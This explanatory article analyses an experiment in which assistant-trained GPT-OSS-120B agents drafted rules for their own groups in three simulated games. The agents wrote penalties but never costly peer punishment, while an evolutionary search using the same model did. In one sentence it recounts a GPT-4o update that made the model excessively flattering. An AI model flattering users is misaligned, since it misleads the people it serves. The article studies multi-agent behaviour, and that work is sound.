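# Do assistant-trained language models avoid sanctions when they write rules for a group?

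## Group rules, free riders and the kinds of sanction

Groups that share a benefit usually have rules about who must help produce it. Farmers have them for irrigation channels, fishing towns for inshore waters, and teams of software agents need them for whatever they build together. Such a rule tends to set out what each member owes and what happens to a member who does not deliver. The second part is the sanction, which is any consequence, such as a fine or expulsion, meant to make breaking the rule less attractive.

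Developers now use large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as agents that work in groups, and some let the agents write the group's rules. Most of these models have been trained to be helpful and harmless assistants. Do they avoid sanctions when they write rules, and if so, does the training cause it? The question comes from an experiment in *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), in which agents writing rules for their own group never proposed costly punishment in thirty runs.

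Who drafts the rules matters because the drafter decides what the members vote on. If a tool never appears in any draft, the group goes without it and never considers it. The drafter also decides who will bear the burden of enforcement, and a drafter who belongs to the group may have to bear it.

### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with an experiment called the public goods game. Each member receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

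payoff = (e − c) + (m × C) / N

*e* is the member's endowment, *c* is the member's contribution, *C* is the sum of all contributions, *m* is the multiplier and *N* is the number of members. The first term is what the member kept, and the second is an equal share of the multiplied pot. The game is a dilemma only if *m* is between 1 and *N*. If *m* is below 1, the pot shrinks and the group is better off without it. Selfish members contribute anyway when *m* is above *N*, because each token returns more than a token to the member who gave it.

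Niranjani and colleagues used groups of six members with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. If all six contribute everything, the pot holds 60 tokens, grows to 90 and pays each member 15. If one member keeps its tokens, the pot holds 50, grows to 75 and pays each member 12.5. The five contributors then finish with 12.5 each, while the sixth finishes with 22.5 because it also kept its original 10. If nobody contributes, each member finishes with 10.

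Each token put in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, and the giver gets back a sixth of that, or 0.25. The giver therefore loses 0.75 per token, whatever the others do, while the other five members gain 1.25 in total. A member who cares only about its own tokens gives nothing. If all six do this, they finish with 10 tokens each, instead of the 15 they would have had by giving everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classifies this as a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

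A free rider is a member who takes an equal share of the common benefit while contributing little or nothing. In the bare game, a contributor who spots one can only stop contributing too. This is a poor remedy because withholding 10 tokens takes 2.5 from the free rider and the same amount from each of the four members who did nothing wrong. A rule can target the free rider more precisely.

### Six responses to a free rider

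| Response | Who pays | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | The punisher, who gives up some payoff to reduce the target's | Any member willing to do it |
| Administrative penalty | The offender; no single member pays directly | A central authority |
| Exclusion | The member who loses its place or its share | Whoever controls membership |
| Reward | The giver, or a fund | The giver or the fund, each time somebody complies |
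| Redistribution | Members who hold more than the average | Whoever controls the accounts |
| Making the breach impossible | Whoever builds the constraint | The designer, once, in advance |

Peer punishment, administrative penalties and exclusion count as sanctions here because each attaches a consequence to breaking a rule. The other three instead change how much a member gains from free riding, or whether free riding is possible.

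With **peer punishment**, a member in the game of Niranjani and colleagues can spend one token to take three from somebody else. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the same rate. In the six-player example, a free rider earns 22.5 tokens, 7.5 more than it would have earned by contributing. Two punishment tokens take away 6, which doesn't cancel that gain. Three take away 9 and leave the free rider with 13.5, less than the 15 it would have earned by contributing. If three members spend one token each, each of them drops from 12.5 to 11.5. The fee represents the burdens of confronting somebody outside the laboratory; *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* mentions possible retaliation and the energy spent.

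An **administrative penalty** can punish a free rider without taking tokens from the contributors. If a rule says that anyone who contributes nothing loses 8 tokens, the free rider finishes with 14.5 and the contributors keep their 12.5. But this works only if there is an authority that can see the contributions and take the tokens.

Group members can fund a sanctioning institution themselves through pool punishment, in which they pay into a punishment fund before they know whether anyone will free-ride. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, liken this to paying for a police force. As Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) explain in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, paying in advance means that the cost stays the same even when there are no offenders, whereas the cost of peer punishment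 rises with the number of offenders and is zero when there are none.

**Exclusion** works well in this example. If the group removes the free rider, the five remaining contributors put in 50, which grows to 75 and gives them 15 each, as much as they had when all six cooperated. The excluded member has only its original 10. But the formula overstates the benefit of exclusion, because the multiplier stays at 1.5 however small the group becomes. A real group that expels a member may lose skills or labour it needs, and it also loses the chance that the member will reform.

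**Rewards** are most expensive when everyone contributes. A member gains 7.5 tokens by withholding, so the rule must pay each contributor at least 7.5 to match that. When all six contribute, the rewards total at least 45 tokens a round, half of the multiplied pot, whereas a threat of peer punishment costs nothing when everyone complies. Rewards may still help a group to get started. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which a fund that rewards cooperators allows pool punishment to become established and then disappears.

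**Redistribution** applies to everyone, so it needs no accusation. If a rule collects all holdings after each round and divides them evenly, a group of six with one free rider has 85 tokens in total, or about 14.17 each. If the sixth member had also contributed, each would hold 15, so withholding leaves the free rider 0.83 tokens worse off. A partial levy, with the proceeds shared equally, makes contributing the better choice only if it takes more than nine tenths of each member's holdings. A smaller levy narrows the gap between free riders and contributors but leaves free riding profitable.

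The last option is to **make the breach impossible**. For example, software could move 10 tokens from each endowment into the pot before anyone has a choice. Computer scientists who design groups of software agents call this regimentation. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) contrasts it with regulation, under which agents can break a rule and face the consequences. *Governing Governance* (2017) identifies two drawbacks of regimentation: somebody must be able to build the constraint, and it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. The same work gives a railway example of the alternative, in which passengers who board without a ticket are fined and a guard removes those who refuse to pay, so exclusion backs up an administrative penalty. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that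 designers often cannot regiment every action, so most systems need some way to enforce rules after a breach.

### Second-order free riding

Peer punishment has a weakness that the price list doesn't show, which is that members can benefit from it without paying for it. Suppose the three members who each spent a token get the free rider to contribute in the next round. Each of the five existing contributors then receives 15 instead of 12.5. The three punishers have each spent 1 to gain 2.5, while the other two have gained 2.5 without spending anything. Each punisher would have done better to let someone else punish, but if all five contributors reason that way, nobody punishes and the free rider still doesn't contribute.

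Second-order free riding means leaving punishment to others while enjoying the cooperation it brings. The term has long been used in the social sciences. Heckathorn (1989) compared the two levels of the problem in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*.

The obvious way to get members to punish free riders is to punish those who don't. Sigmund and colleagues describe two difficulties with this. First, punishing the non-punishers is also a burden, so some members will leave that to others as well, and the same problem recurs at each further level of punishment. Second, when everybody contributes there is nobody to punish, so members who would punish can't be told apart from those who would not. Non-punishers can then become more common without anyone noticing, until a free rider appears and goes unpunished.

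A punishment fund makes it easier to detect members who don't pay for punishment, because its records show who has paid. Sigmund and colleagues model a group whose members copy whoever earns more and may opt out of the game. If nobody fines members who contribute but do not pay for punishment, peer punishers prevail over pool punishers. If the fund fines those members too, pool punishers prevail, and average income falls because the fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. The model assumes purely selfish members, so it covers the effects of incentives but not of anger, fairness or habit.

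### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a club's rule book, it will continue with what such documents usually contain, such as fines and expulsions. Developers then turn it into an assistant. They begin with instruction tuning, which trains the model on many requests paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Ratings can shape a model's manner in ways that nobody planned. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, after the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal.

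Developers also train models on written principles. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists harm minimization among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), another of the five, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. One way to instil such principles is deliberative alignment. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes it, the model first learns to recall written safety rules and reason about them, and then earns rewards from a second model that judges its answers. OpenAI used this method on GPT-OSS-120B, the model behind the thirty runs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its purpose as teaching the models to refuse a wide range of harmful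 requests, to resist attempts to get around those refusals, and to respect the order of priority among instructions. The card also notes that the models have a personality similar to those in ChatGPT. (The five values came more than a year later and cannot have shaped this model.)

A model that has learned to avoid harm and please the people it deals with might leave peer punishment out of its rules even where it would work, because it looks like a proposal that one member harm another. The model might still include an impersonal clause about deductions for late payment, which reads like ordinary office policy. The nearest published argument is about bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training for agreeableness gives an agent a reason to concede too early. That argument doesn't involve writing sanctions, so extending it to rule-writing is a guess.

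There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes firm limits that mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. Taking three tokens from a player in a game is none of these. Helpfulness should also make a model more willing to propose sanctions, since a helpful model ought to offer a group rules that work. The hypothesis therefore requires the training to have affected behavior it did not target. That can happen, and OpenAI warns that models may generalize from training in ways it did not intend, but there needs to be evidence that it happened here.

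Niranjani and colleagues attribute the absence of punishment to something other than assistant training. They call it "structural", because a group that governs itself is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. Self-interest would also explain it, even without assistant training. A member who expects to pay for punishing others has good reason to prefer a penalty that an authority applies for free. These explanations make different predictions about a model that writes rules for a group it does not belong to. If assistant training is the cause, the model should still leave out peer punishment. If the cause is membership, or the prospect of paying for enforcement, the model no longer has that reason to leave it out.

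## Thirty runs in which agents wrote their own rules

Niranjani and colleagues ran thirty simulations, ten in each of three settings. In every run, six copies of GPT-OSS-120B played in two teams of three and paused every ten turns to write rules for themselves. Runs in the same setting differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as where resources lie on a map.

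One setting was the public goods game already described, which lasted 40 rounds. Each round, a player could spend up to three tokens on punishing someone. Players could see what the others had contributed in the previous round and how much wealth each had built up.

The second setting was a gridworld, a small map of squares on which agents move around and collect things. This one had 36 squares and lasted 80 turns. One team gathered wood for a shelter, and the other gathered stone and gems for a market. An agent could see only its own square and the eight around it. It could attack another agent, with a 25% chance of success, or try to steal from one, with a 40% chance.

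In the third setting, six traders exchanged five kinds of goods for 40 rounds. Each started with a private stock and a private target, and could propose a trade, accept or reject one, or do nothing.

### An overseer that removes the weakest

In all three settings, a program called the overseer removed one agent every ten turns. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the overseer in an earlier gridworld to put the agents under pressure. That gridworld lasted 40 turns, so four removals left at most two of the six agents. The new gridworld lasted 80 turns, so the overseer would have removed all six by turn 60, and the results list no survivors in any gridworld run.

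The overseer judged agents differently in each setting. In the gridworld it removed whoever had deposited the least, so free riders already risked removal before anyone wrote a rule. In trading it removed the trader furthest from its target. In the public goods game it removed the poorest player. All players received the same share of the pot, so their wealth could differ only by what they kept back and by any punishment. Without punishment, the overseer therefore removed the player who had contributed the most.

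This changes the value of peer punishment. Suppose five players contribute everything in a round and the sixth contributes nothing, leaving the free rider with 22.5 tokens and the others with 12.5 each. If one contributor spends a token on punishment, the free rider drops to 19.5 and the punisher, with 11.5, becomes the poorest player. If all five spend a token, they have 11.5 each and the free rider, with 7.5, is the one at risk of removal. A rule requiring everyone to punish would have helped the contributors, whereas punishing alone could get a player removed.

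### Proposing and voting

Each run began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, each adding, modifying or repealing a rule. For each proposal, the agent filled in a form with the rule's name, the text for agents to read, a one-line summary, a priority level and a justification. All agents then voted for or against each proposal, or abstained, and gave a brief reason. A proposal passed if it had more votes for than against. The software included a debate phase, but the researchers switched it off, so agents could not answer objections or defend their proposals beyond the written justification. Rules that passed were added to every agent's instructions for the following turns.

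The proposal prompt introduces the agent as a participant in a constitutional deliberation in its society. It supplies the current rules, a summary of how the simulation is going and the agent's own total contributions. It then tells the agent to consider whether:

- any rules are unhelpful or counterproductive, given the results so far;
- agents are being eliminated, and what patterns explain it;
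- gaps in the rules lead to poor outcomes;
- changes to existing rules could better balance survival and productivity.

These questions cover elimination, as a problem to explain, but not free riding or enforcement. An agent that follows the prompt literally will look for ways to keep weak members alive, and a rule that takes tokens from a player moves that player closer to elimination. The printed template also never mentions the punish action. Players of the public goods game learn about it from a separate prompt for play, where they are also told that punishment is costly and that they should use it strategically.

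The voting prompt has questions about whether an amendment will improve stability and cooperation, whether it fits the group's demonstrated needs, and whether anyone could exploit it or it could have unintended consequences. A clause that lets players take tokens from one another is easy to criticize on that last point. The prompt has no question about whether a rule can be enforced.

The agents deliberated eight times in the gridworld and four times in each of the other settings, with fewer members each time. In the gridworld, if the overseer kept to its schedule, nobody was left to vote in the last two rounds. In the public goods game, at most three players remained for the last deliberation, and they tended to be the ones who had contributed the least. These players had the most to lose from a rule against free riders, and they made the final decisions on the rule set that the researchers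 later counted.

### Penalties in 29 rule sets out of 30

Niranjani and colleagues count a rule as peer punishment only if it tells an agent to bear the cost itself. In the public goods game this means the punish action. In the gridworld they also looked for rules that use attack or theft as a deterrent. They sorted the final rule set of each run into categories, with these results:

| Type of rule in the final rule set | Gridworld (10 runs) | Public goods (10 runs) | Trading (10 runs) | Total (30 runs) |
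|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Administrative penalty | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Minimum contribution | 10 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| Redistribution | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Mentoring or collaboration bonus | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Communication norm | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |

All but one of the groups wrote some penalty for breaking their rules. The exception was a public goods run that also had no minimum contribution and no redistribution. Typical clauses from the thirty runs include a minimum contribution of 7 tokens and a 5% penalty for anyone who falls below a threshold.

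The paper's text reports administrative penalties in roughly half of all runs, but its table shows them in 29 of 30. The run-by-run entries add up to 29, so the table is more reliable. The figure in the text may come from the redistribution column, since exactly half of the runs included redistribution. If half of the groups had written no penalties, a general dislike of sanctions would be a natural explanation. Since 29 rule sets include penalties, only the avoidance of a specific kind of sanction needs explaining.

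### A gridworld code that pays its free riders

For each setting, the paper prints the final rules of the deliberation run that scored highest. The gridworld group ended with seven rules. The main one requires each agent to earn at least 2 contribution points every five turns. An agent that falls slightly short can claim an exemption up to twice, and one that falls further short loses 5% of its resource share in the next cycle. According to the text, this penalty used to be 10%, so the members had voted to halve it. An agent that misses the minimum for the first time also gets a mentor from among the higher contributors.

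A separate rule requires two "meaningful contributions" every ten turns and imposes a 10% cut on agents that fall short. An agent penalized twice in a row under this rule gets a one-time increase of 7%, and one that fails three times in a row gets a mentor and a temporary 5% bonus to help it recover. Agents that mentor others get 7% more, and those that complete a task together get 5% more. No agent's share can fall below 5% of the communal total.

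The most generous clause reserves 12% of communal resources for agents who missed the minimum and divides it in proportion to how far each fell short. Suppose there are 100 units to share, and one of the six agents contributes nothing while the others meet the minimum. That agent gets all 12 reserved units. If the other 88 are shared equally, each of the six gets about 14.7. The two penalties take about 2.2 units from the agent that contributed nothing, leaving it with about 24.5, far more than the others. The rule would let it keep collecting from this fund for five cycles in a row.

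Penalties are a minor part of this penalty system. Three amendments are visible in the text, and they made the code more lenient: one halved a penalty, another added the mentor and the recovery bonus for repeated failures, and the third enlarged the redistribution fund. A harmless assistant might well write such a code, but so might any agent that had just been asked in its prompt why members were being eliminated, and the summaries of several rules list survival or recovery as their purpose.

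### A public goods code with a relief fund

The public goods group ended with three rules. One requires every player to contribute at least 1% of their current wealth each round and forbids contributing more than 10% of it. A player with 120 tokens, a plausible total after ten rounds, would have to contribute 1.2 tokens and could keep the other 8.8 of that round's 10-token endowment. The rule's summary describes the 1% minimum as a reduction. The 10% maximum prevents anyone with fewer than 100 tokens from contributing their full endowment. Players that poor at this stage would mostly be the ones who had given a lot while others gave little.

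Under this rule, the system automatically adjusts contributions outside the range, deducting what is missing and returning what is over. Niranjani and colleagues offer it as their worked example of an administrative penalty, but the deduction takes only what the player already owed. If the system worked as written, nobody could break the rule, which makes it closer to regimentation than to punishment. The count of 29 therefore includes some rules that are barely sanctions.

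The second rule collects 5% of total wealth each round and shares it among the poorest quarter of the surviving players if inequality is high. Inequality counts as high if the poorest player has less than 70% of the richest player's wealth, or if the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.30. A quarter of six players is 1.5, and the rule doesn't specify whom to pay in that case. Generous players are usually the poor ones in this game, so these transfers could have protected contributors without anyone being accused of free riding.

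The third rule creates an emergency relief fund. A player whose wealth falls below 20% of the average receives a one-time transfer of 5% of the communal pool, at most once every ten rounds. The stated aim is to prevent premature elimination. The fund can change which player is eliminated but not how many are, because the overseer always removes the poorest player.

### Warnings and improvement plans for traders

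The trading group wrote the strictest of the three codes, which resembles a company's personnel policy. Each trader must contribute at least 0.5 "contribution units" a round, a unit the trading game doesn't use. A trader that falls short gets a warning. After three warnings in a row, it goes on a performance improvement plan and faces elimination at the next review unless it completes the plan. A good record over five rounds suspends the warnings.

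A second rule requires traders to reach at least 70% of their goals. After two consecutive warnings, a trader has its contribution share cut by 10% and is put on an improvement plan. It is eliminated only if it gets a third warning and its five-round average is still below 70%. A trader that averages 80% or more cannot be eliminated, even if it comes last in the review. The remaining rule requires everyone to post a useful trading insight each round and rewards those who do so consistently.

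A group of assistant-trained agents adopted a severe sanction, the threat of eliminating a member. The overseer was already going to eliminate someone every ten rounds, and most of the conditions in the group's code would have protected traders from this, so on balance the group was trying to narrow the use of an existing penalty. Even so, its members agreed to text that allowed an underperforming colleague to be removed. None of the three codes requires members to give up anything of their own to act against an offender, apart from the time a mentor spends helping.

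### An authority that never acted

All these penalties need somebody to apply them. In the gridworld code, the overseer is supposed to track contributions and exemptions, apply the reduced penalty, and then top up anyone who falls below the survival floor. The public goods code relies on automatic adjustment. The trading code assumes an overseer that reads warnings and respects exemptions.

No such authority existed. In the simulation loop that Kumar and colleagues published for the earlier gridworld, the overseer's only action is to eliminate an agent every ten turns. Niranjani and colleagues confirm that no overseer adjusted contributions in their runs, and that agents read the rules and decided whether to comply. The gridworld also had no communal stock to divide into shares, since agents deposited what they gathered in their team's project. No agent had ever received the penalty for missing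 the minimum when the members halved it.

A clause with a 5% fine therefore worked as a request. The agents may not have known this when they wrote the first rules, because the prompt doesn't tell them who will carry out the rules or what the overseer can do. So the penalties are fair evidence of what the agents were willing to write, but poor evidence of what they would have voted for after watching a fellow member pay a fine.

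In the public goods game, players could see everybody's wealth, so over ten rounds an attentive player might have noticed that the deductions were never made. Members could then penalize an offender only by using the punish action, which none of the final codes mentions. The agents may have left it out to avoid the cost of enforcement. A simpler explanation is that the model was reproducing the form of the documents it had learned from. People who write staff handbooks and club rules can state a penalty without working out who will collect it, because management or a committee will enforce it.

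### Did no run ever propose punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues write in the abstract that no deliberation run "ever proposed punishment". In the appendix they narrow this claim to costly peer punishment and acknowledge that many rules contain the words "penalty" or "punishment". They report that these words always refer to adjustments by the simulation or the overseer.

The table is better evidence of which rules the agents adopted than of which rules they proposed. It covers only the final rule sets, which the researchers classified by matching the names and texts of adopted rules against keywords. It therefore omits proposals that the members voted down and rules that they adopted but later repealed. In a public goods run, the agents had 14 to 18 chances to propose rules over the four rounds, depending on whether the overseer acted before or after each deliberation. With two proposals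 allowed each time, a single run could produce 28 to 36 proposals. The printed code from that setting has three rules, so most of the possible proposals would not appear in the table.

In another simulation, reported in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents legislating for a shared fishery readily drafted laws that would remove members but frequently voted them down. Someone who saw only the laws in force would have underestimated how often the agents thought of expulsion. The same could be true of peer punishment in the thirty runs, if even one agent suggested it and a majority voted against it.

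Keyword matching can also misjudge the rules it does cover. A search for "punish" might miss a rule that players should "spend a token against" low contributors. But the researchers seem to have read the matches in context, since they describe what the words referred to, and such a rule would probably have stood out in a code of three. The count of zero is therefore probably right for the final rule sets. The records needed to check the wider claim may well exist, because the researchers archived action logs for every run, and the form required a justification for each proposal and a reason for each vote.

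The published scores hint that agents punished one another during play. Each run's score is half its productivity plus 0.3 times its survival rate, minus 0.2 times a conflict measure, which the appendix defines for the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment. The paper lists conflict as zero in every public goods run, yet in eight of the ten deliberation runs the score is lower than productivity and survival alone would give, by more than rounding can explain. In the run with the largest gap, productivity and survival give 0.3375, but the reported score is 0.331. A conflict value of about 0.03, meaning that roughly 3% of tokens were spent on punishment, would account for the difference.

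That inference depends on which definition of conflict the researchers used, because the main text describes conflict in this game as free riding within a team. If the appendix is right, some agents punished others as players but left punishment out of the rules they adopted. They would then have been reluctant to make punishment a duty, but not generally unwilling to hurt another player.

### What a count of zero can establish

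Zero cases in thirty runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

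upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 runs the limit is 9.5%. So the data are compatible with a world in which nearly one group in ten would end up with a rule for peer punishment. (A common shortcut, 3 divided by *n*, gives 10%.)

Thirty is a generous number, however, because the three settings did not offer the same opportunities to punish. Only the public goods game had an action designed for punishing others at a cost to the punisher. A trader could refuse a useful exchange with somebody, but the researchers did not count boycotts as peer punishment. The gridworld falls in between, since an attack uses up the attacker's turn and may remove the victim. The limit is 13.9% if the 20 gridworld and public goods runs count, and 25.9% if only the public goods runs do.

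Ten runs could easily miss a rule that only a minority of groups adopt. If one group in five adopted peer punishment, ten runs would still produce no example about 11% of the time. The runs do show, with reasonable confidence, that GPT-OSS-120B adopts such rules in fewer than a third of groups under these conditions.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable for one model with one set of prompts because each run used a separate seed. The limits it gives don't apply to other models, and more runs of GPT-OSS-120B would only make the estimate for that model more precise. They also apply only to final rule sets, not to proposals, whose frequency nobody has published.

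### A reluctance to sanction one's own members

Niranjani and colleagues contrast a self-governing group, which is reluctant to sanction its own members, with an outside optimizer, which is free of that reluctance and arrives at the enforcement that game theory predicts will work. Their optimizer used the same model and did produce a rule for peer punishment, which gives the explanation some support.

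The researchers' explanation, as worded, conflicts with their own table. Groups reluctant to sanction their members would probably not have written penalties into 29 of 30 codes or threatened somebody with elimination. A narrower explanation fits better, that the groups accepted sanctions against members but did not require members to bear the cost of imposing them. This is also closer to the researchers' definition of peer punishment, which depends on that cost.

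The design can't rule out other explanations even for the narrower version. Every agent that wrote rules was a group member, faced elimination and answered a prompt that emphasized elimination and left out the punish action. In the public goods game, each agent also voted in a group that kept losing its most generous players. Any of these conditions could have kept peer punishment out of the rules. The model's training could have done so too, and the experiment can't test this because all the agents came from the same assistant-trained model, with no base model for comparison. The outside optimizer also differed from the deliberating groups in its instructions and its ability to test drafts, as well as in its position.

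Some of this would be easy to test. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-120B under an open licence, so other researchers can run the same model with one thing changed at a time. They could give the proposal form to an agent outside the group that will never have to punish anyone, mention the punish action in the form, or let the groups deliberate without an overseer. The justifications and voting reasons from the original thirty runs would also help. If agents rejected peer punishment because it would hurt a fellow member, that would favor the researchers' account. If they objected that punishing would leave them worse off, that would suggest self-interest. If the idea never came up, the wording of the prompt and the model's drafting habits would be the first explanations to check.

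## The same model wrote a punishment rule when it designed from outside

Niranjani and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B write rules for groups it did not belong to. They used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a rule set and a program keeps the versions that score best in simulation. The resulting rules for the public goods game ordered members to spend their own tokens on punishing low contributors. Every deliberating group had left out such an order.

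### Thirty rounds of rewriting and testing

The search ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source program that improves code by trial and error. The rule set was a short piece of Python code that returned a list of rules, and the list began empty. The program then repeated the same cycle 30 times:

1. It picked a stored rule set and sent it to GPT-OSS-120B, with feedback from earlier simulations that included a log of the agents' moves.
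2. The model rewrote the rule set, adding, changing or removing whatever it liked.
3. After a quick check of the code, six agents, also running on GPT-OSS-120B, played a full game under the new rules.
4. The program scored the game and decided whether to store the new version.

The program sorted rule sets into a grid by complexity and score. To survive, a new version had to beat only the rule set in its own cell, which kept some variety in the collection. The program kept three separate populations of ten rule sets each, called islands, and moved the best fifth of each island to the next every five iterations. Kumar and colleagues, who designed this set-up, had seen a search with a single island get stuck on rules that made agents send messages almost every turn.

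Each version played only one game during the search, so luck helped decide which ones survived. The researchers then tested the final rule set in ten further games, where it applied unchanged from the first round. They write that evolution "reliably discovers" costly punishment, but the evidence for reliability is one rule set. They publish one evolved set for each of the three settings, and only the public goods set contains peer punishment.

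### A score that counts punishment as harm

The search tried to maximize what the researchers call the stability score:

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Each component runs from 0 to 1. In the public goods game, productivity is the players' average wealth divided by what each would have earned if all six had contributed fully for 40 rounds. Survival is the share of players left at the end. The overseer fixed survival at one third, so it added 0.1 to every score. Conflict is the tokens spent on punishment divided by all the tokens in the game.

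Punishment therefore lowers the score in two ways. Each punishment token raises conflict and removes 4 tokens from the group's wealth, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. At the standard multiplier of 1.5, the lost wealth lowers the score almost seven times as much as the added conflict. The search prompt included this formula, so the penalty for using punishment was in the model's input when it wrote its punishment rule.

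### One token against a low contributor

The evolved public goods code has three rules. The highest-priority rule requires every player to contribute 10 tokens each round, and the lowest-priority rule requires them to announce that they will. The middle rule, MinimalPunishFreeRider, applies when somebody contributed less than 10 in the previous round, and it requires each player to "punish that player with one token". Players should do this for every low contributor but "never spend more than one punishment token in a round", which is impossible when there is more than one low contributor.

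In the six-player example, it takes three punishment tokens to cancel the 7.5 that a free rider gains. If all five other players follow the rule, they remove 15 at a cost of 1 each, and the free rider ends up 7.5 tokens worse off than if it had contributed. Nobody runs the risk of elimination that comes with punishing alone. The rule continues to deter a lone free rider as the group shrinks, by a smaller margin:

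| Players left | Gain from withholding 10 tokens | Loss if every other player spends one token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

Two free riders at once would defeat the rule. In a group of six, the other four players could remove only 12 tokens between them, or 6 from each offender, which is less than the 7.5 each would have gained. The rule is also crude, because a player who gives 9 tokens instead of 10 gains only 0.75 but faces the same loss of 15 as one who gives nothing. And it doesn't penalize players who leave the punishing to others.

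Punishing an offence costs the group more than the offence itself. Withholding ten tokens costs the group 5 tokens of growth, while five punishers destroy 20 tokens of wealth in response. The rule is worth having only if the threat prevents most offences.

Language model agents may not respond to such a threat. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Half of all repeat offences came within one game hour of the sanction. The paper attributes this to agents acting from their prompts and profiles, which sanctions don't change. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulated players with people, whose final contributions rise by roughly twelve tokens when a public goods game includes a punishment stage. The simulated players did not reproduce that effect. The evolved rule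 is part of every agent's prompt, so its text could influence agents even if actual losses would not.

### Better scores in two settings out of three

The evolved rules beat the deliberated ones in the gridworld and the public goods game. In trading, the differences were small enough to be chance. These are the average scores over ten games each:

| Setting | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
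|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

In the gridworld, the evolved code doesn't punish low contributors either, so it is hard to maintain there that the lack of punishment in the deliberated rules explains much of the difference, as Niranjani and colleagues think. Agents completed 92% of their projects on average under the evolved rules, against 70% under the deliberated rules. The seven evolved rules mostly tell agents when to gather, deposit and share. The last one forbids an agent to attack or steal, except against somebody who has attacked it in the same turn. The researchers regard this as deterrence through a credible threat, but no attack or theft took place in any of the ten games, so the threat was never carried out.

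The evolved trading code has no sanctions. It tells traders to make honest offers, accept fair ones, say what they need and avoid hoarding.

### The score that full contribution gives by itself

In the public goods game, the evolved groups scored almost exactly what a group would score if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. Six players over 40 rounds would make 240 player-rounds, but the overseer removes a player every ten rounds, which leaves 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180. Productivity under full contribution is therefore 180/240 = 0.75, and the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475. The ten evolved games averaged 0.744 for productivity and 0.472 for the score.

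Nothing could have scored higher at this multiplier, although the researchers put the ceiling at about 0.6. Once players obeyed the first rule, the punishment rule could improve almost nothing. It may have helped by making players afraid to withhold, or it may equally have survived the search because an unused rule doesn't lower the score. Running the code again without that rule would show which, but the paper reports no such test.

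The comparison favors the evolved rules in two other ways. They called for players to give all 10 tokens, while the deliberated clauses that the paper quotes call for less. They also applied from the first round, while the deliberating groups played ten rounds, a third of all player-rounds, before they could write any rules. If a group had contributed as little as groups without rules until that point and then adopted a perfect rule, it would still have scored only about 0.44. The late start could account for more than a third of the gap between 0.376 and 0.472.

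### How much the players really punished

The paper reports a conflict of zero, but most of the deliberating groups scored too low for that to be true, as did the groups without rules. The size of the shortfall shows how many tokens players spent on punishment. Total wealth then shows how much they contributed, because each token in the pot adds half a token at a multiplier of 1.5 and each punishment token removes four.

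A second experiment provides a check on this method. The researchers repeated the game with multipliers of 1.0 and 0.75, leaving the evolved rules unchanged. At 1.0 the pot neither grows nor shrinks, so wealth can disappear only through punishment. Both the missing wealth and the shortfall in scores imply that groups without rules spent 58 tokens a game on punishment and that deliberating groups spent 11.

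Here are the estimates for all three multipliers, as averages per game. The players received 1,800 tokens in each game.

| Multiplier | Rules | Score | Share of tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.336 | 12% | 45 |
| 1.5 | Deliberated | 0.376 | 35% | 28 |
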